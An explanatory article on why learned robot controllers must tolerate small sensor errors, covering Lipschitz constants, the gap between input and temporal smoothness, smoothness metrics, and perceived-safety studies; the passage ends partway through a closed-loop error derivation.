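# Why learned robot controllers must tolerate small input errors, and why smooth-looking motion does not show that they do

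## What is a learned robot controller, and what counts as a small change in its input?

A learned robot controller is a neural network that turns a robot's sensor readings into motor commands many times a second. Instead of engineers writing its rules by hand, a training procedure adjusts the network's weights until the robot performs its task. Roboticists call the result a policy. Such controllers can be very capable. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, studied one that had walked a four-legged robot through a mission of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition held underground. But sensor readings are never exactly right, so a controller's safety depends partly on how much its commands change when a reading is slightly wrong. A command may shift by a similarly small amount, or it may jump far enough to knock the robot over or swing a limb into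 a bystander.

### One control cycle

ANYmal, a quadruped made by ANYbotics, is the standard research example. It has 12 motorised joints. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) lists the three on each leg as hip abduction (the leg swings sideways), hip flexion (it swings forwards and back) and the knee.

At the start of each cycle, encoders measure the angle of each joint, and an inertial measurement unit (IMU) in the body measures how fast the body turns and accelerates. No sensor measures the body's tilt or travelling speed directly, so a program called the state estimator infers both from the IMU and joint readings. A planted foot should stay still, so the movement of the joints above it reveals the movement of the body. The network receives these estimates, the joint readings and the operator's velocity command, and it outputs 12 target angles, one per joint. A proportional-derivative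 (PD) controller then applies a torque to each joint, acting like a spring and a damper. One part of the torque grows with the gap between the target and actual angles, and the other opposes the joint's speed. The legs move, the sensors take new readings, and the network runs again 20 milliseconds after its previous run.

A network controlling the ANYmal robot usually produces 50 outputs a second. The motor side runs faster. In *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025), ANYmal's motion controller ran at 400 Hz and the network ran on every eighth tick. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues sent the network's outputs straight to the motors as joint targets, without filtering them or checking them against constraints. In a set-up like theirs, an erratic output reaches the legs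 within one cycle.

The network's observation is the full list of numbers it receives at each cycle. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) lists 48 entries for a "blind" ANYmal controller, one without terrain sensing. The last column of the table below gives the random error that Rudin and colleagues added to each entry during training, with sizes based on measurements from the real robot.

| Part of the observation | Entries | Added error |
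|---|---|---|
| Body velocity | 3 | ±0.01 m/s |
| Body turning rate | 3 | ±0.2 rad/s |
| Direction of gravity relative to the body | 3 | ±0.05 |
| Velocity command | 3 | none |
| Joint angles | 12 | ±0.01 rad |
| Joint speeds | 12 | ±1.5 rad/s |
| Previous joint targets | 12 | none listed |

Researchers call this kind of problem high-dimensional continuous control. It is continuous because each input and output can take any value within a range, and high-dimensional because there are many of them. Rounding each input to one of ten levels would still leave 10^48 combinations, too many to list the right action for each or to test them all. Controllers that sense the terrain have even longer observations. The version in *Bridging the Gap* adds 187 terrain heights, for a total of 235 entries, and the underground controller that Shi and colleagues studied takes 341, including a short history of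 joint movements.

### How training produces a controller

Training scores a controller's behaviour with a cost function, which assigns each pair of state and action a number that is low if the designer wants it and high if not. A reward function is the same with the sign reversed. Rudin and colleagues used a weighted sum of nine reward terms. The main term is based on the gap between commanded and actual walking speed and uses the formula exp(−gap²/0.25), so a perfect match scores 1 and a miss of 0.5 m/s scores about 0.37. Other terms penalise joint torques, joint accelerations, collisions and rapid changes in the joint targets, and one rewards longer steps because they look better. The designer chooses the weights, and a cost function can be misspecified, so that the behaviour with the best score is not the one the designer had in mind.

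In reinforcement learning, the controller improves by trial and error. It acts, the simulator returns a new state and a reward, and the training algorithm makes actions that led to higher total reward more likely. This total is called the return, and it usually includes a discount factor γ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … Rudin and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots in parallel for 24 steps each, updated the network, and repeated this 1,500 times. Training took under 20 minutes on one graphics processor and covered about 34 days of simulated experience. They then ran the trained network on a physical ANYmal robot, a step known as sim-to-real transfer.

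Imitation learning starts from an expert's demonstrations instead. *Smooth Imitation Learning via Smooth Costs and Smooth Policies* (Chaudhary and Ravindran, 2021) divides it into two approaches. Behaviour cloning fits the network directly to recorded pairs of state and expert action. Its weakness is that small mistakes take the robot into states the expert never visited, for which the network has no examples. The other approach recovers a cost function from the demonstrations and trains the controller to minimise it. In the adversarial version, a second network learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the controller's, its output serves as the cost, and training alternates between the two networks. The designer does not have to write a cost function by hand, but Chaudhary and Ravindran point out that existing methods did not guarantee that the controller would respond smoothly to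 its inputs.

### Where input errors come from, and how large they are

A perturbation is a small change in the observation that does not correspond to any change in the robot's true state. Joint angles have the smallest errors, and Shi and colleagues treat errors from modern encoders as negligible. Tilt and velocity have larger errors because the robot has to infer them.

Cheap inertial sensors have a bias, a small constant offset in their readings. The estimator adds up readings over time, so the offset accumulates as drift. Dellaert, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *Four Simple Proprioceptive Estimators for Legged Robots*, note that the bias may not stay constant over long runs or when the temperature changes. They compared seven estimators on recordings from a Spot robot, and on an indoor corridor course the orientation error ranged from about 1° to almost 26°. These figures cover all three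 axes, including heading. A walking controller like the one described above receives the direction of gravity but no compass heading, so the figures overstate the error that matters for balance.

Errors in tilt alone are much smaller. Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Invariant Extended Kalman Filter for Legged Robot State Estimation*, compared estimates from several filters with motion capture during 60-second runs of their quadruped LeoQuad and found root-mean-square errors of 0.13° to 0.36° in roll and pitch. Root-mean-square errors don't show peaks, and Shi and colleagues recorded peak orientation errors of almost 3° with ANYmal on flat indoor ground. Velocity errors on LeoQuad ranged from about 0.02 to 0.15 m/s and were largest in a bouncing trot on rough ground. Even the smallest exceeds the ±0.01 m/s of noise that Rudin and colleagues added in training. The robots and estimators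 differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that training noise can be smaller than the errors on real robots.

Delay also causes error, because a late observation describes a state the robot has already left. If the body pitches at 1 rad/s, a reading that is 20 ms old is wrong by 0.02 rad, or about 1.1°. At 200 ms, the error is ten times as large. Real systems span this range. The simulated tests in *LoComposition* (2026) added a 20 ms delay between the controller's output and the motors. This raised the velocity error of a bouncy gait from 0.17 to 0.47, but that of a gait that always kept a foot on the ground only from 0.19 to 0.26. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) describes a low-cost robot whose software includes a 200 ms delay buffer, equal to five control steps at 25 Hz. Only 15 of that controller's 60 inputs came from real sensors, and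 the software set the input for the body's forward speed to 0.7 times the commanded speed.

Cameras and laser scanners add errors in measuring the surroundings. Rudin and colleagues allowed for errors of ±0.1 m in each terrain height during training, but the real height map was still so poor that they capped the commanded speed at 0.6 m/s. For a robot arm guided by cameras, *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the position of the external camera by ±5 cm per axis and its angle by ±2°. Changes in lighting are harder to quantify because a shadow or a reflection alters thousands of pixel values together. Designers usually prepare for them by varying the scene's appearance in training, as *Emergent Dexterity* did by randomising the colour, texture and shininess of surfaces.

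An error's pattern over time matters as well as its size. Random noise takes a new value at each cycle, so much of it cancels out. If the gravity reading carries uniform noise of up to ±0.05, or about 3° of tilt, averaging over the 50 cycles in one second reduces the typical error to about a quarter of a degree. Averaging does not reduce a persistent error of 3°. Persistent errors are common in practice. *Multi-IMU Sensor Fusion for Legged Robots* (2025) explains that the bias estimate can drift while a robot stands still, and that leg-based speed estimates are always too low when the foot rolls during contact. Shi and colleagues also observe that real estimation errors do not switch frequently between positive and negative.

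Small errors are hardest to tolerate when they are deliberately chosen to do the most damage. Shi and colleagues trained a second network to search for such a sequence of errors. They limited each error to 3° and its change per cycle to 0.3°, and these errors, combined with chosen velocity commands, made ANYmal fall. The search is informative even if nobody attacks the robot, because it estimates the worst that errors of a given size can do, which random trials are poor at finding.

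### Measuring sensitivity

The standard measure of how strongly a controller reacts is the Lipschitz constant. Write π(o) for the action that the controller produces for observation o. The constant is the smallest number L for which

‖π(o₁) − π(o₂)‖ ≤ L · ‖o₁ − o₂‖

holds for every pair of observations, where the bars denote the length of the difference. It is thus the largest ratio of change in action to change in observation.

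A tilt error of 3° is 0.052 rad, and it changes the gravity entries of the observation by the same amount. If the controller's Lipschitz constant L is 5, the error can move any joint target by at most 0.26 rad, or about 15°. If L is 50, the bound is 2.6 rad, or about 150°, which rules out almost nothing a leg joint could do. A controller with a large L may still respond only slightly to most errors, because L limits only the largest possible response. L also depends on the units, since the observation mixes radians with metres per second, so the constants of two controllers are comparable only if their designers scaled the inputs in the same way.

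A global constant covers all observations, so the single steepest spot determines its value. A local constant covers only the neighbourhood of one observation. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, 2026) explains that recent work prefers local constants because a low global constant makes the controller smooth everywhere, even where the task requires it to react sharply.

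A controller's Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes per unit change in each input, near the current observation. For a blind ANYmal controller, it has 12 rows, one for each joint target, and 48 columns, one for each input. If the entry for the left front knee and the forward component of gravity is 5, an error of 0.052 in that component moves the knee target by about 0.26 rad. Multiplying the table by a small observation error gives the approximate change in all 12 targets. The table's largest singular value is the largest factor by which it can scale the size of any error, and this is the local Lipschitz constant at that point.

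### Why networks can be steep where training never looked

A fully connected network with ordinary activation functions has a finite Lipschitz constant. Shi and colleagues bound it from above by the product of the layers' weight norms, but this product can be very large. Three layers with a norm of 10 each, for example, give a bound of 1,000. Ordinary training does not specifically keep the constant low, because the reward depends on the actions the controller takes in the states it reaches, not on the network's slope between those states. Kobayashi and Yamanaka Identify a further cause that is specific to reinforcement learning. The algorithm adjusts the controller towards actions with a high estimated future return, and errors in that learned estimate can produce extreme outputs.

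The states that a robot reaches are also a small part of the possible inputs. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* examined a released recording of 10,000 simulated time steps from ANYmal D and found a single trotting gait with a stride of 27 steps, about twenty different velocity commands and no falls. In data like these, the joint angles, joint speeds and turning rate change together with the body's tilt. A sensor error shifts only the gravity entries, so the network receives a combination that walking would rarely produce.

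Training can leave a network sensitive to input changes in directions that its training data never covered. Each training update changes the first-layer weights by a combination of the training inputs, so if no input has a component in some direction, the weights in that direction keep their random initial values. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves a version of this for two-layer networks. When the data lie in a flat subspace, training leaves a large gradient at right angles to it, and the gradient is larger when the data occupy fewer dimensions. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) reaches a related result for data that vary slightly in the neglected directions, where training converges much more slowly. Both results concern classifiers, and robot training usually adds noise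 to every sensor entry, which puts at least some data in the missing directions. The results therefore make steep regions in a controller plausible but do not prove that any given controller has them.

Errors of the same size in each input can move a controller's output further when there are more inputs. If a joint target has a modest sensitivity of 0.5 to each input, on a common scale, an error of 0.05 in one input moves the target by 0.025 rad. If all 48 inputs are wrong by that amount with random signs, most of the effects cancel and the target typically moves by about 0.17 rad. If the sign of each error matches the sign of the network's sensitivity to that input, the effects add up to 1.2 rad. With 235 inputs, the target typically moves by about 0.38 rad when the signs are random and by 5.9 rad, nearly a full turn of the joint, when they match.

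## How does robustness to input errors differ from motion that looks smooth?

Robustness describes how a robot behaves when its observations are wrong. Smooth-looking motion is weak evidence of robustness because the robot's observations may have been right the whole time. Conversely, a controller that barely reacts to sensor errors can still make a robot move in visible jerks. Robustness and smooth motion are easy to confuse because researchers use "smooth" for several different properties.

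### Three meanings of "smooth"

A controller has input smoothness if it gives similar actions for similar observations. Many papers call this spatial smoothness, and the Lipschitz constant measures it. A controller has temporal smoothness if it gives similar actions for successive observations along the path the robot follows. Motion is visually smooth if people see no jerks or shaking. A running robot is robust if it stays safe and on task despite errors in its observations. Input smoothness contributes to robustness by limiting how much a small observation error can change the command.

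Chaudhary and Ravindran give reasons for wanting smooth controllers "ranging from critical (robot safety) to aesthetic (visual appeal)". Their formal definition is input smoothness, which fits safety better than visual appeal, and their results section mixes the two. In one experiment, they trained controllers for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Smoothing only the learned cost function gave the highest return, 3,715, but the controller's average sensitivity to small changes in its input was 68.67. Smoothing the controller as well cut the sensitivity to 9.56 and the return to 3,643. Chaudhary and Ravindran describe this as giving up return for "visual smoothness". However, they calculated the sensitivity score by altering the observations and comparing the resulting actions, which does not measure how the hopper's motion looked.

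An automated sports camera should move smoothly because viewers prefer fluid movements that keep the play adequately in frame to jittery ones that aim for perfect framing. In *Smooth Imitation Learning for Online Sequence Prediction*, Le, Kang and colleagues (2016) trained a controller to point a camera during basketball games. It received noisy estimates of the players' positions and learned from a human operator's camera angles. They compare two cameras that make the same mistake. One corrects it quickly with a jerk, and the other drifts back gradually. The gradual correction leaves the camera further from the ideal angle for longer, but it makes the better broadcast. A legged robot that has started to tip over, however, may need the quick correction.

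The simplest controller that Le and colleagues describe chooses each camera angle with the formula

aₜ = (f(xₜ, aₜ₋₁) + λ·aₜ₋₁) / (1 + λ)

where xₜ is the player data, aₜ₋₁ is the previous angle, f is a learned prediction of the best angle, and λ sets the strength of the smoothing. If λ is 9, the camera moves a tenth of the way from its previous angle to the predicted one at each step. The smoothing applies only to the previous action, and Le and colleagues deliberately place no such limit on the response to the player data. For f they used regression trees, whose output normally jumps when an input crosses a threshold. A small error in one player's position could therefore change the predicted angle a great deal, and the camera would glide smoothly towards the wrong part of the court.

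A mistake like that matters little in a broadcast. The camera's movement also does not affect where the players run, whereas a robot's action changes what it observes next. Chaudhary and Ravindran point out that the method of Le and colleagues makes actions similar in successive states, even if those states are far apart. Chaudhary and Ravindran's own method makes actions similar in states that are close together, including those the robot does not visit in succession.

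### A bound on how fast the action changes

Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put input and temporal smoothness into one formula. Let s be the robot's true state and ε the sensor error, so that the controller receives the observation o = s + ε. Let J be the controller's Jacobian at that observation. By the chain rule, the action a changes over time at the rate

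da/dt = J·ds/dt + J·dε/dt

The first part comes from the robot's real movement and the second from changes in the sensor error. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths. J also stretches any vector by at most its largest singular value, written ‖J‖. Together these two facts give

‖da/dt‖ ≤ ‖J·ds/dt‖ + ‖J‖·‖dε/dt‖

In the first term, J multiplies the direction in which the robot moves, so only the controller's slope along that path matters. The second term uses ‖J‖, the slope in the steepest direction, because the direction of the error is unknown. Temporal smoothness keeps the first term small, and input smoothness keeps ‖J‖ small.

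In a noise-free demonstration, such as a run in an ideal simulator, the input error ε is zero and the second term vanishes. The demonstration therefore tests the controller along only one path and not in any other direction. A demonstration on a real robot includes some sensor error, but it tests only the errors that occurred during that run.

Ahn and colleagues also apply the worst-case step to the first term, which gives a looser bound:

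‖da/dt‖ ≤ ‖J‖·(‖ds/dt‖ + ‖dε/dt‖)

A small ‖J‖ therefore limits both kinds of change, so an input-smooth controller is also temporally smooth as long as its true inputs change slowly. But a temporally smooth controller need not be input-smooth, because a small slope along the path does not limit the slope in other directions.

Both bounds limit how quickly the action changes, not how wrong it is. If a sensor has a constant bias, dε/dt is zero and the error term disappears, so the robot can move smoothly even though its action may be wrong at every cycle. The Lipschitz constant L limits the size of that mistake to at most L·‖ε‖.

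### Smooth motion from a fragile controller

A hypothetical wheeled robot follows a straight line at constant speed. Its observation has two entries, the distance x travelled along the line and the sideways offset y from it, both in metres. Its steering command is tanh(1000·y), which lies between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right). While the robot stays exactly on the line, y and the steering command are both 0 at every cycle, so the motion looks smooth.

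If the position sensor is wrong by 2 mm, the observed offset is 0.002 and the command becomes tanh(2), or 0.96, so the robot applies 96% of full steering. An error of 2 mm in the other direction gives −0.96.

The bound shows why the clean run did not reveal the controller's sensitivity to input errors. On the line, the Jacobian J is the row (0, 1000) and the robot's velocity is (v, 0), where v is its speed. Their product is zero, so the first term of the bound is zero. The second term contains the norm ‖J‖, which is 1,000.

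The example is artificial, but experiments on a drone show a milder version of the same problem. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks to make a quadrotor turn at the rates its pilot requested. They rewarded some networks for temporal smoothness, some for input smoothness and some for both. They compared these networks with a conventional proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller and with Neuroflight, an earlier neural-network controller with a heavily tuned reward. The table gives a roughness score for the motor commands, multiplied by 1,000. Lower scores mean smoother commands.

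| Controller | Roughness in simulation | Roughness in flight | Tracking error in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 0.29 | 0.40 | 5.0°/s |
| Neuroflight | 3.23 | 4.30 | 5.2°/s |
| Temporal smoothness only | 0.056 | 1.10 | 7.8°/s |
| Input smoothness only | 0.021 | 0.37 | 14.9°/s |
| Both | 0.021 | 0.16 | 9.3°/s |

The networks trained only for temporal smoothness gave commands about five times smoother than the PID controller's in simulation, but almost three times rougher in flight. Ranking the controllers by smoothness in simulation would have put these two in the wrong order. The networks trained only for input smoothness also gave much rougher commands in flight than in simulation, though these were about as smooth as the PID controller's. The comparison between simulation and flight does not isolate sensor error, because a real drone's motors and aerodynamics also differ from the simulator's.

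Ahn and colleagues ran a cleaner test in which only the observations changed. They trained controllers for the simulated Hopper with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and measured the roughness of their commands with and without sensor noise. In clean runs, controllers trained with a penalty on temporal roughness had a roughness score of 0.26, compared with 1.51 for those trained without it. Adding random errors of up to half of each reading's normal standard deviation raised the scores to 1.43 and 2.50 respectively. The penalty still helped, but the penalised controllers' commands were now almost as rough as those of the unpenalised controllers in clean runs. Their clean score was therefore a poor guide to how steady their commands would be with noisy sensors.

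### Jerky motion from an input-smooth controller

Conversely, a controller that tolerates small input errors can still produce jerky motion if its target jumps. Suppose a robot arm's controller sets the speed of a joint to 0.5 times the gap between the target angle and the current angle. Its Lipschitz constant with respect to the gap is 0.5 per second, so a sensor error of 0.002 rad changes the commanded speed by only 0.001 rad/s. But if an operator moves the target by 2 rad between two control cycles, the commanded speed jumps from 0 to 1 rad/s in 20 milliseconds, and the arm visibly lurches.

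In the bound, ‖J‖ is small but the true input changes very fast. The 2 rad jump in 0.02 seconds is a rate of 100 rad/s, and multiplying that by 0.5 gives a change in commanded speed of 50 rad/s per second. The controller is working correctly, and a designer who wants gentler motion can move the target gradually instead of changing the network. The lurch may startle someone or strain the gearbox, but it does not show that the controller overreacts to sensor errors.

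Input smoothness gives less protection when a vision system confuses two objects and the estimated target position jumps. The observation error is then as large as the jump, and a small Lipschitz constant guarantees a small response only when the error is small.

### Why filtering the output does not settle the matter

Engineers often smooth a shaky command with a low-pass filter, which lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones. A common version blends each new command with the filter's previous output:

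yₜ = 0.1·aₜ + 0.9·yₜ₋₁

Here aₜ is the network's command and yₜ is the command that reaches the motors. This is the same calculation as the camera formula with λ = 9, if the camera's predicted angle does not depend on its previous angle.

The filter works well against errors that keep changing sign. If the network's command alternates between +1 and −1 every cycle, the output settles into a swing of about ±0.05. The filter also reduces the standard deviation of independent random noise in the command to about 23% of its original size.

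A filter that adds 90% of its previous output to 10% of the network's new command smooths the motion but does not remove a constant error. Suppose the correct command is 0, but a persistent bias in a tilt reading makes the network output 1 at every cycle. Starting from 0, the filter's output is 0.1 after one cycle, 0.19 after two, 0.271 after three and 1 − 0.9ⁿ after n. At 50 cycles per second, the motors receive 65% of the wrong command after 0.2 seconds and 93% after half a second. Because the output rises gradually, the robot makes the wrong movement without any visible jerk.

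The line-following robot would behave the same way. With a constant sensor error of 2 mm, its filtered steering command would reach 0.63 after 0.2 seconds and then approach 0.96. The filter slows the effect of the sensor error on steering but does not reduce its final size.

Filtering also delays correct commands. When the network's command changes slowly, this filter's output lags behind it by about nine cycles, or 180 milliseconds. If the robot needs to step sideways to regain its balance, it receives the command to do so late.

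Mysore and colleagues also found that adding filters to a network trained without them made control worse, even on a simple task where the controller had to bring one number to a target value. A filter that averages past commands, like the one above, caused slight overshoot and oscillation. Another standard type, a finite impulse response filter, caused a complete loss of control. They had tuned both filters to work with a PID controller. They explain that a filter changes how the system responds to commands, so the network was no longer controlling the system it had learned to control. They had some success on simple tasks when they trained networks with the filter in place and gave them a history of past states, but they could not make this work on the drone.

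A robot's mass also acts as a filter, because a heavy limb or frame cannot follow a command that reverses many times a second. Rough commands can therefore produce accurate motion. In flight, Neuroflight's commands were about ten times rougher than those of the PID controller, yet the drone followed the pilot almost equally well, with an average error of 5.2°/s compared with 5.0°/s. But the drone drew an average of 22.9 amperes with Neuroflight and 8.1 with the PID controller. Rough commands like these made the motors overheat, a problem that someone watching only the drone's path could have missed.

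### What smoothness metrics measure

Researchers have several ways to put a number on smoothness, and most of them describe the motion or the commands from one run.

The oldest of the common ones uses jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. Flash and Hogan proposed in 1985 that people move their hands so as to minimise the squared jerk summed over the movement:

∫ (d³x/dt³)² dt

For a movement from rest to rest over a distance D in time T, the path with the least squared jerk is

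x(t) = D·(10(t/T)³ − 15(t/T)⁴ + 6(t/T)⁵)

The hand starts slowly, reaches its highest speed halfway and slows down again. Many robots use this minimum-jerk curve because it resembles human reaching.

The raw integral depends strongly on speed. For the minimum-jerk curve it equals 720·D²/T⁵, so the same movement done at half the speed scores 32 times lower. *Controlling a robotic arm for functional tasks using a wireless head-joystick*, a case study of a child who steered a robot arm with head movements, removes this effect by multiplying the integral by T³ and dividing it by the square of the peak speed. Every minimum-jerk movement then scores about 205, whatever its length and duration. A robot hand therefore gets the same ideal score for following a minimum-jerk curve to the wrong place as to the right one.

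Spectral arc length measures the same kind of smoothness using frequencies. It splits a movement's speed over time into slowly and quickly varying components, plots their sizes against frequency and measures the length of the resulting curve. A single uninterrupted movement gives a short, simple curve, while stops and restarts add ripples that lengthen it. Researchers usually report the length as a negative number, so values closer to zero mean smoother motion.

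The roughness score of Mysore and colleagues applies to the commands instead of the visible motion. It splits the command signal into n frequency components and computes

Sm = 2/(n·fₛ) · Σ Mᵢ·fᵢ

where Mᵢ is the size of the component at frequency fᵢ, and fₛ is the number of commands per second. Multiplying by frequency gives fast jitter a large weight. A 25 Hz tremor of size 0.1 contributes 2.5 to the sum, more than a 1 Hz swing of size 1, which contributes 1. Mysore and colleagues used a weighted sum because the networks' commands often had jitter spread over many frequencies, with no distinct peak to measure. They warn that scores from different tasks are not necessarily comparable. A constant command scores zero, even if it is constantly wrong.

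Chaudhary and Ravindran measure the controller itself. At each state in a set of recorded runs, they search nearby observations for the one that changes the action most, then divide the change in action by the change in observation. The average of these ratios over all the states estimates the local Lipschitz constant, and computing it does not require the robot to make a visible mistake.

This score can be too low because the search can miss the steepest nearby direction. Averaging can also hide a rare dangerous state. If the ratio is 1 at 999 states and 1,000 at one state, the average is only about 2. The score also covers only states near those visited in the recorded runs.

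The next table applies all four metrics to the two invented examples.

| Metric | Computed from | Line follower in a clean run | Arm with a jumping target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated squared jerk | Path of the robot | 0 | High |
| Spectral arc length | Speed of the robot | Smooth | Less smooth |
| Frequency-weighted score | Commands over time | 0 | High |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | Actions at altered observations | Up to 1,000 | 0.5 |

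The controller that gives almost full steering for a 2 mm error scores better on the first three metrics. Only the last metric shows that it is the more fragile of the two. A designer can still use the first three to look for sensitivity by deliberately adding sensor errors and measuring how much the scores change, as Ahn and colleagues did with the frequency-weighted score. A constant error may not change the scores much, so the designer also has to check where the robot went.

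### Does smoother motion make people feel safer?

Designers also want smooth motion for its effect on people nearby. *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) distinguishes absolute physical safety from perceived physical safety. Perceived safety is a person's own assessment of the risk, and it depends on trust, comfort, past experience, emotional state and the setting. People may want a delivery robot to keep its distance, for example, but accept a caregiving robot at close range.

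Experiments that compare smoother with less smooth motion have mixed results. Some of the evidence for smoother motion comes from handovers, in which a robot passes an object to a person. *An Experimental Validation and Comparison of Reaching Motion Models for Unconstrained Handovers* (2021) reports that in earlier work people perceived a robot with minimum-jerk motion as safer and reacted to it sooner. *A Joint Motion Model for Human-Like Robot-Human Handover* (2018) compared a human-like motion with a conventional one on a humanoid robot and an industrial robot. On average, people rated their feeling of safety 4.1 with the human-like motion and 3.8 with the conventional one, a statistically significant difference. For the humanoid alone, the ratings were 4.4 and 4.27, which did not differ significantly. The type of robot mattered more than the motion, since the humanoid averaged 4.33 over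 both motions and the industrial robot 3.56.

Other experiments found no clear effect of smooth motion on perceived safety. *Differences of Human Perceptions of a Robot Moving* (2020) compared a cleaning robot that sped up and slowed down gradually with one that used a linear speed profile. The researchers expected a pronounced difference but did not find one. *Comparing Subjective Perceptions of Robot-to-Human Handover Trajectories* (2022) asked 32 participants whether they felt safe during four kinds of handover, and their answers did not differ significantly between the four. However, three of the motions were variants of the minimum-jerk curve, so the experiment was a weak test of smooth against rough motion.

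Speed and distance often have a clearer influence. In *Perceived Safety Assessment of Interactive Motions in Human–Soft Robot Interaction*, participants rated 15 motions of a soft robotic hand near or against their forearm. They ranked the hand's speed and closeness as the two most important factors in how safe it felt, and slow touches tended to get the highest ratings. *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) also cites several studies that link a robot's speed to perceived safety. *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users* (2023) found no significant effect of speed on comfort, but its robot moved fairly slowly. Comfort depended instead on how much the robot's working area overlapped with the person's.

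In *Safe Spot* (2024), a study of reactions to a four-legged robot, some participants said that sudden and inconsistent movements made the robot feel less safe. People who had met such a robot in person before rated its safety slightly lower than people who knew such robots only from videos and other media (3.3 compared with 3.5). The researchers had expected the opposite. The difference is small, and earlier experience had no detectable effect on how much room participants gave the robot, but the lower ratings are consistent with videos leaving out some of the behaviour that worries people in person.

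Smooth motion can also make a robot easier to work with. *Movement Information from a Robotic Effector Influences Human Performance During Object Handovers* (2025) tested four speed profiles in virtual reality. Participants started moving earlier and picked up the object more reliably with the minimum-jerk profile than with constant acceleration. But they reacted later at the drop-off with minimum jerk than with any other profile.

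People do not always prefer the smoothest motion either. Hirose, Nishikawa and colleagues (2020), in *Integrated jerk as an indicator of affinity for artificial agent kinematics*, showed 22 people pairs of animations of a robot hand closing its finger and thumb, and asked which looked more natural. Participants generally preferred smoother motion, but their favourite was about as jerky as human movement and slightly rougher than the minimum-jerk version. The laptop experiment could not clearly separate the top two, but the preference for the slightly rougher motion was stronger in virtual reality. These choices show which motion looked natural to people, not which felt safe.

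None of these ratings measures whether the robot is safe. *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (Lopez, Aycard and colleagues, 2026) describes an arm controller that handles physical safety and social impression largely separately. The arm had four styles of behaviour, which combined two speed limits with two distances from the person, and the style significantly affected how socially acceptable participants found the robot. In all four styles, the planner accepts only movements that keep the arm clear of the person's predicted position and end with the arm at rest. The aim is for the arm to have stopped before any collision.

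The planner relies on the robot's observations to keep the arm away from a person's hand. A camera locates the hand, and a neural network predicts where it will go next. If the prediction is wrong, the planner keeps the arm clear of the wrong region. The arm may still move slowly and smoothly, and the person may feel safe beside it.

### Where the properties overlap

When a real robot shakes, the cause is often a controller whose commands change sharply with small changes in input. Sensor noise changes at every cycle, so the commands do too. People can see the shaking if the changes in the commands are large enough, and slow enough for the limbs to follow.

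Ahn and colleagues observed this on a Franka Research 3, a robot arm with seven joints. The task was to bring the end of the arm within 10 cm of a target and hold it there for one second. Controllers trained without any smoothness penalty succeeded every time in simulation, but on the real arm they succeeded on only 8.3% of 36 targets. Their roughness score rose from 4.3 to 6.1, and the arm swung too much to stay near the target. Controllers trained with a temporal penalty alone succeeded on 72% of the targets, and those trained with both temporal and input penalties succeeded on 50%.

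In the same experiments, some controllers gave smooth commands but still failed. With a stricter limit of 5 cm, the controllers with both penalties had the smoothest commands on the real arm and missed all 36 targets. In a second task, placing a cube on a table, the unpenalised controller's commands were smoother on the real robot (0.98) than in simulation (1.70), but its success rate fell from 99% to 40%. The 40% comes from only ten real trials, and a simulator differs from reality in more than sensor error. Still, a designer who looked only for shaking would have missed these failures.

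Shaking can also occur with perfect sensors. In a simple target-tracking task that Mysore and colleagues devised, the ideal action equals the remaining distance to the target, but the trained networks learned something close to a switch between full-sized actions in opposite directions. Suppose the full size is 1 and the remaining distance is 0.3. The controller moves by 1 and overshoots by 0.7, then moves back by 1 and is 0.3 short again, and it repeats this indefinitely. The controller's steep response at the target causes this oscillation, and would also make it overreact to a small sensor error near the target.

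The link between temporal and input smoothness can also be stronger than the two-term bound suggests. Ahn and colleagues proved that penalising differences between successive actions also limits the difference between the actions in two states that can both lead to the same next state. The penalty pulls both actions towards the action in that next state, and so towards each other. In the proof, the average squared difference between the two actions is at most twice the average squared difference between successive actions.

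This gives input smoothness only if nearby states often lead to the same next states, which Ahn and colleagues assume and then test. In all but one of their test settings, controllers trained with only a temporal penalty were about as insensitive to noise as those from several methods that penalise input sensitivity directly. The effect can fail for the line-following robot if every training run stays exactly on the line, because successive steering commands are then always 0 and the penalty is already at its minimum. No training run contains a state 2 mm to the side, so nothing reduces the slope of 1,000 in that direction. Random pushes during training would move the robot off the line, so the penalty would apply to those states too.

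## How does a small sensing error grow into a large movement?

A controller's Lipschitz constant limits how far a wrong reading can shift one command, but not how far the robot then moves. The wrong command puts the robot in a slightly different state, and the next command responds to an observation of that state, even if the sensors are accurate again by then. Each pass through this cycle, called a closed loop, can shrink, preserve or enlarge the original deviation, depending on the robot and the controller.

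### A robot described by one number

Let xₜ be a robot's tilt away from upright at control cycle t, in degrees. Without any correction, the tilt grows by 20% per cycle. The controller observes the tilt with an error εₜ of at most 1° in either direction and applies a correction uₜ in proportion to what it observes:

xₜ₊₁ = 1.2·xₜ + uₜ

uₜ = −k·(xₜ + εₜ)

The number k is the controller's gain, and it is also its Lipschitz constant, because an error of 1° changes the correction by k degrees. Putting the second line into the first gives

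xₜ₊₁ = (1.2 − k)·xₜ − k·εₜ

The factor 1.2 − k determines what happens to a tilt that already exists, and the term k·εₜ adds a new disturbance at every cycle. If k lies between 0.2 and 2.2, the factor lies between −1 and 1 and old disturbances fade. A disturbance of size k shrinks to k·|1.2 − k| after one cycle, to k·|1.2 − k|² after two, and so on. If all the disturbances push the same way at the moment of measurement, they add up to

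k / (1 − |1.2 − k|)

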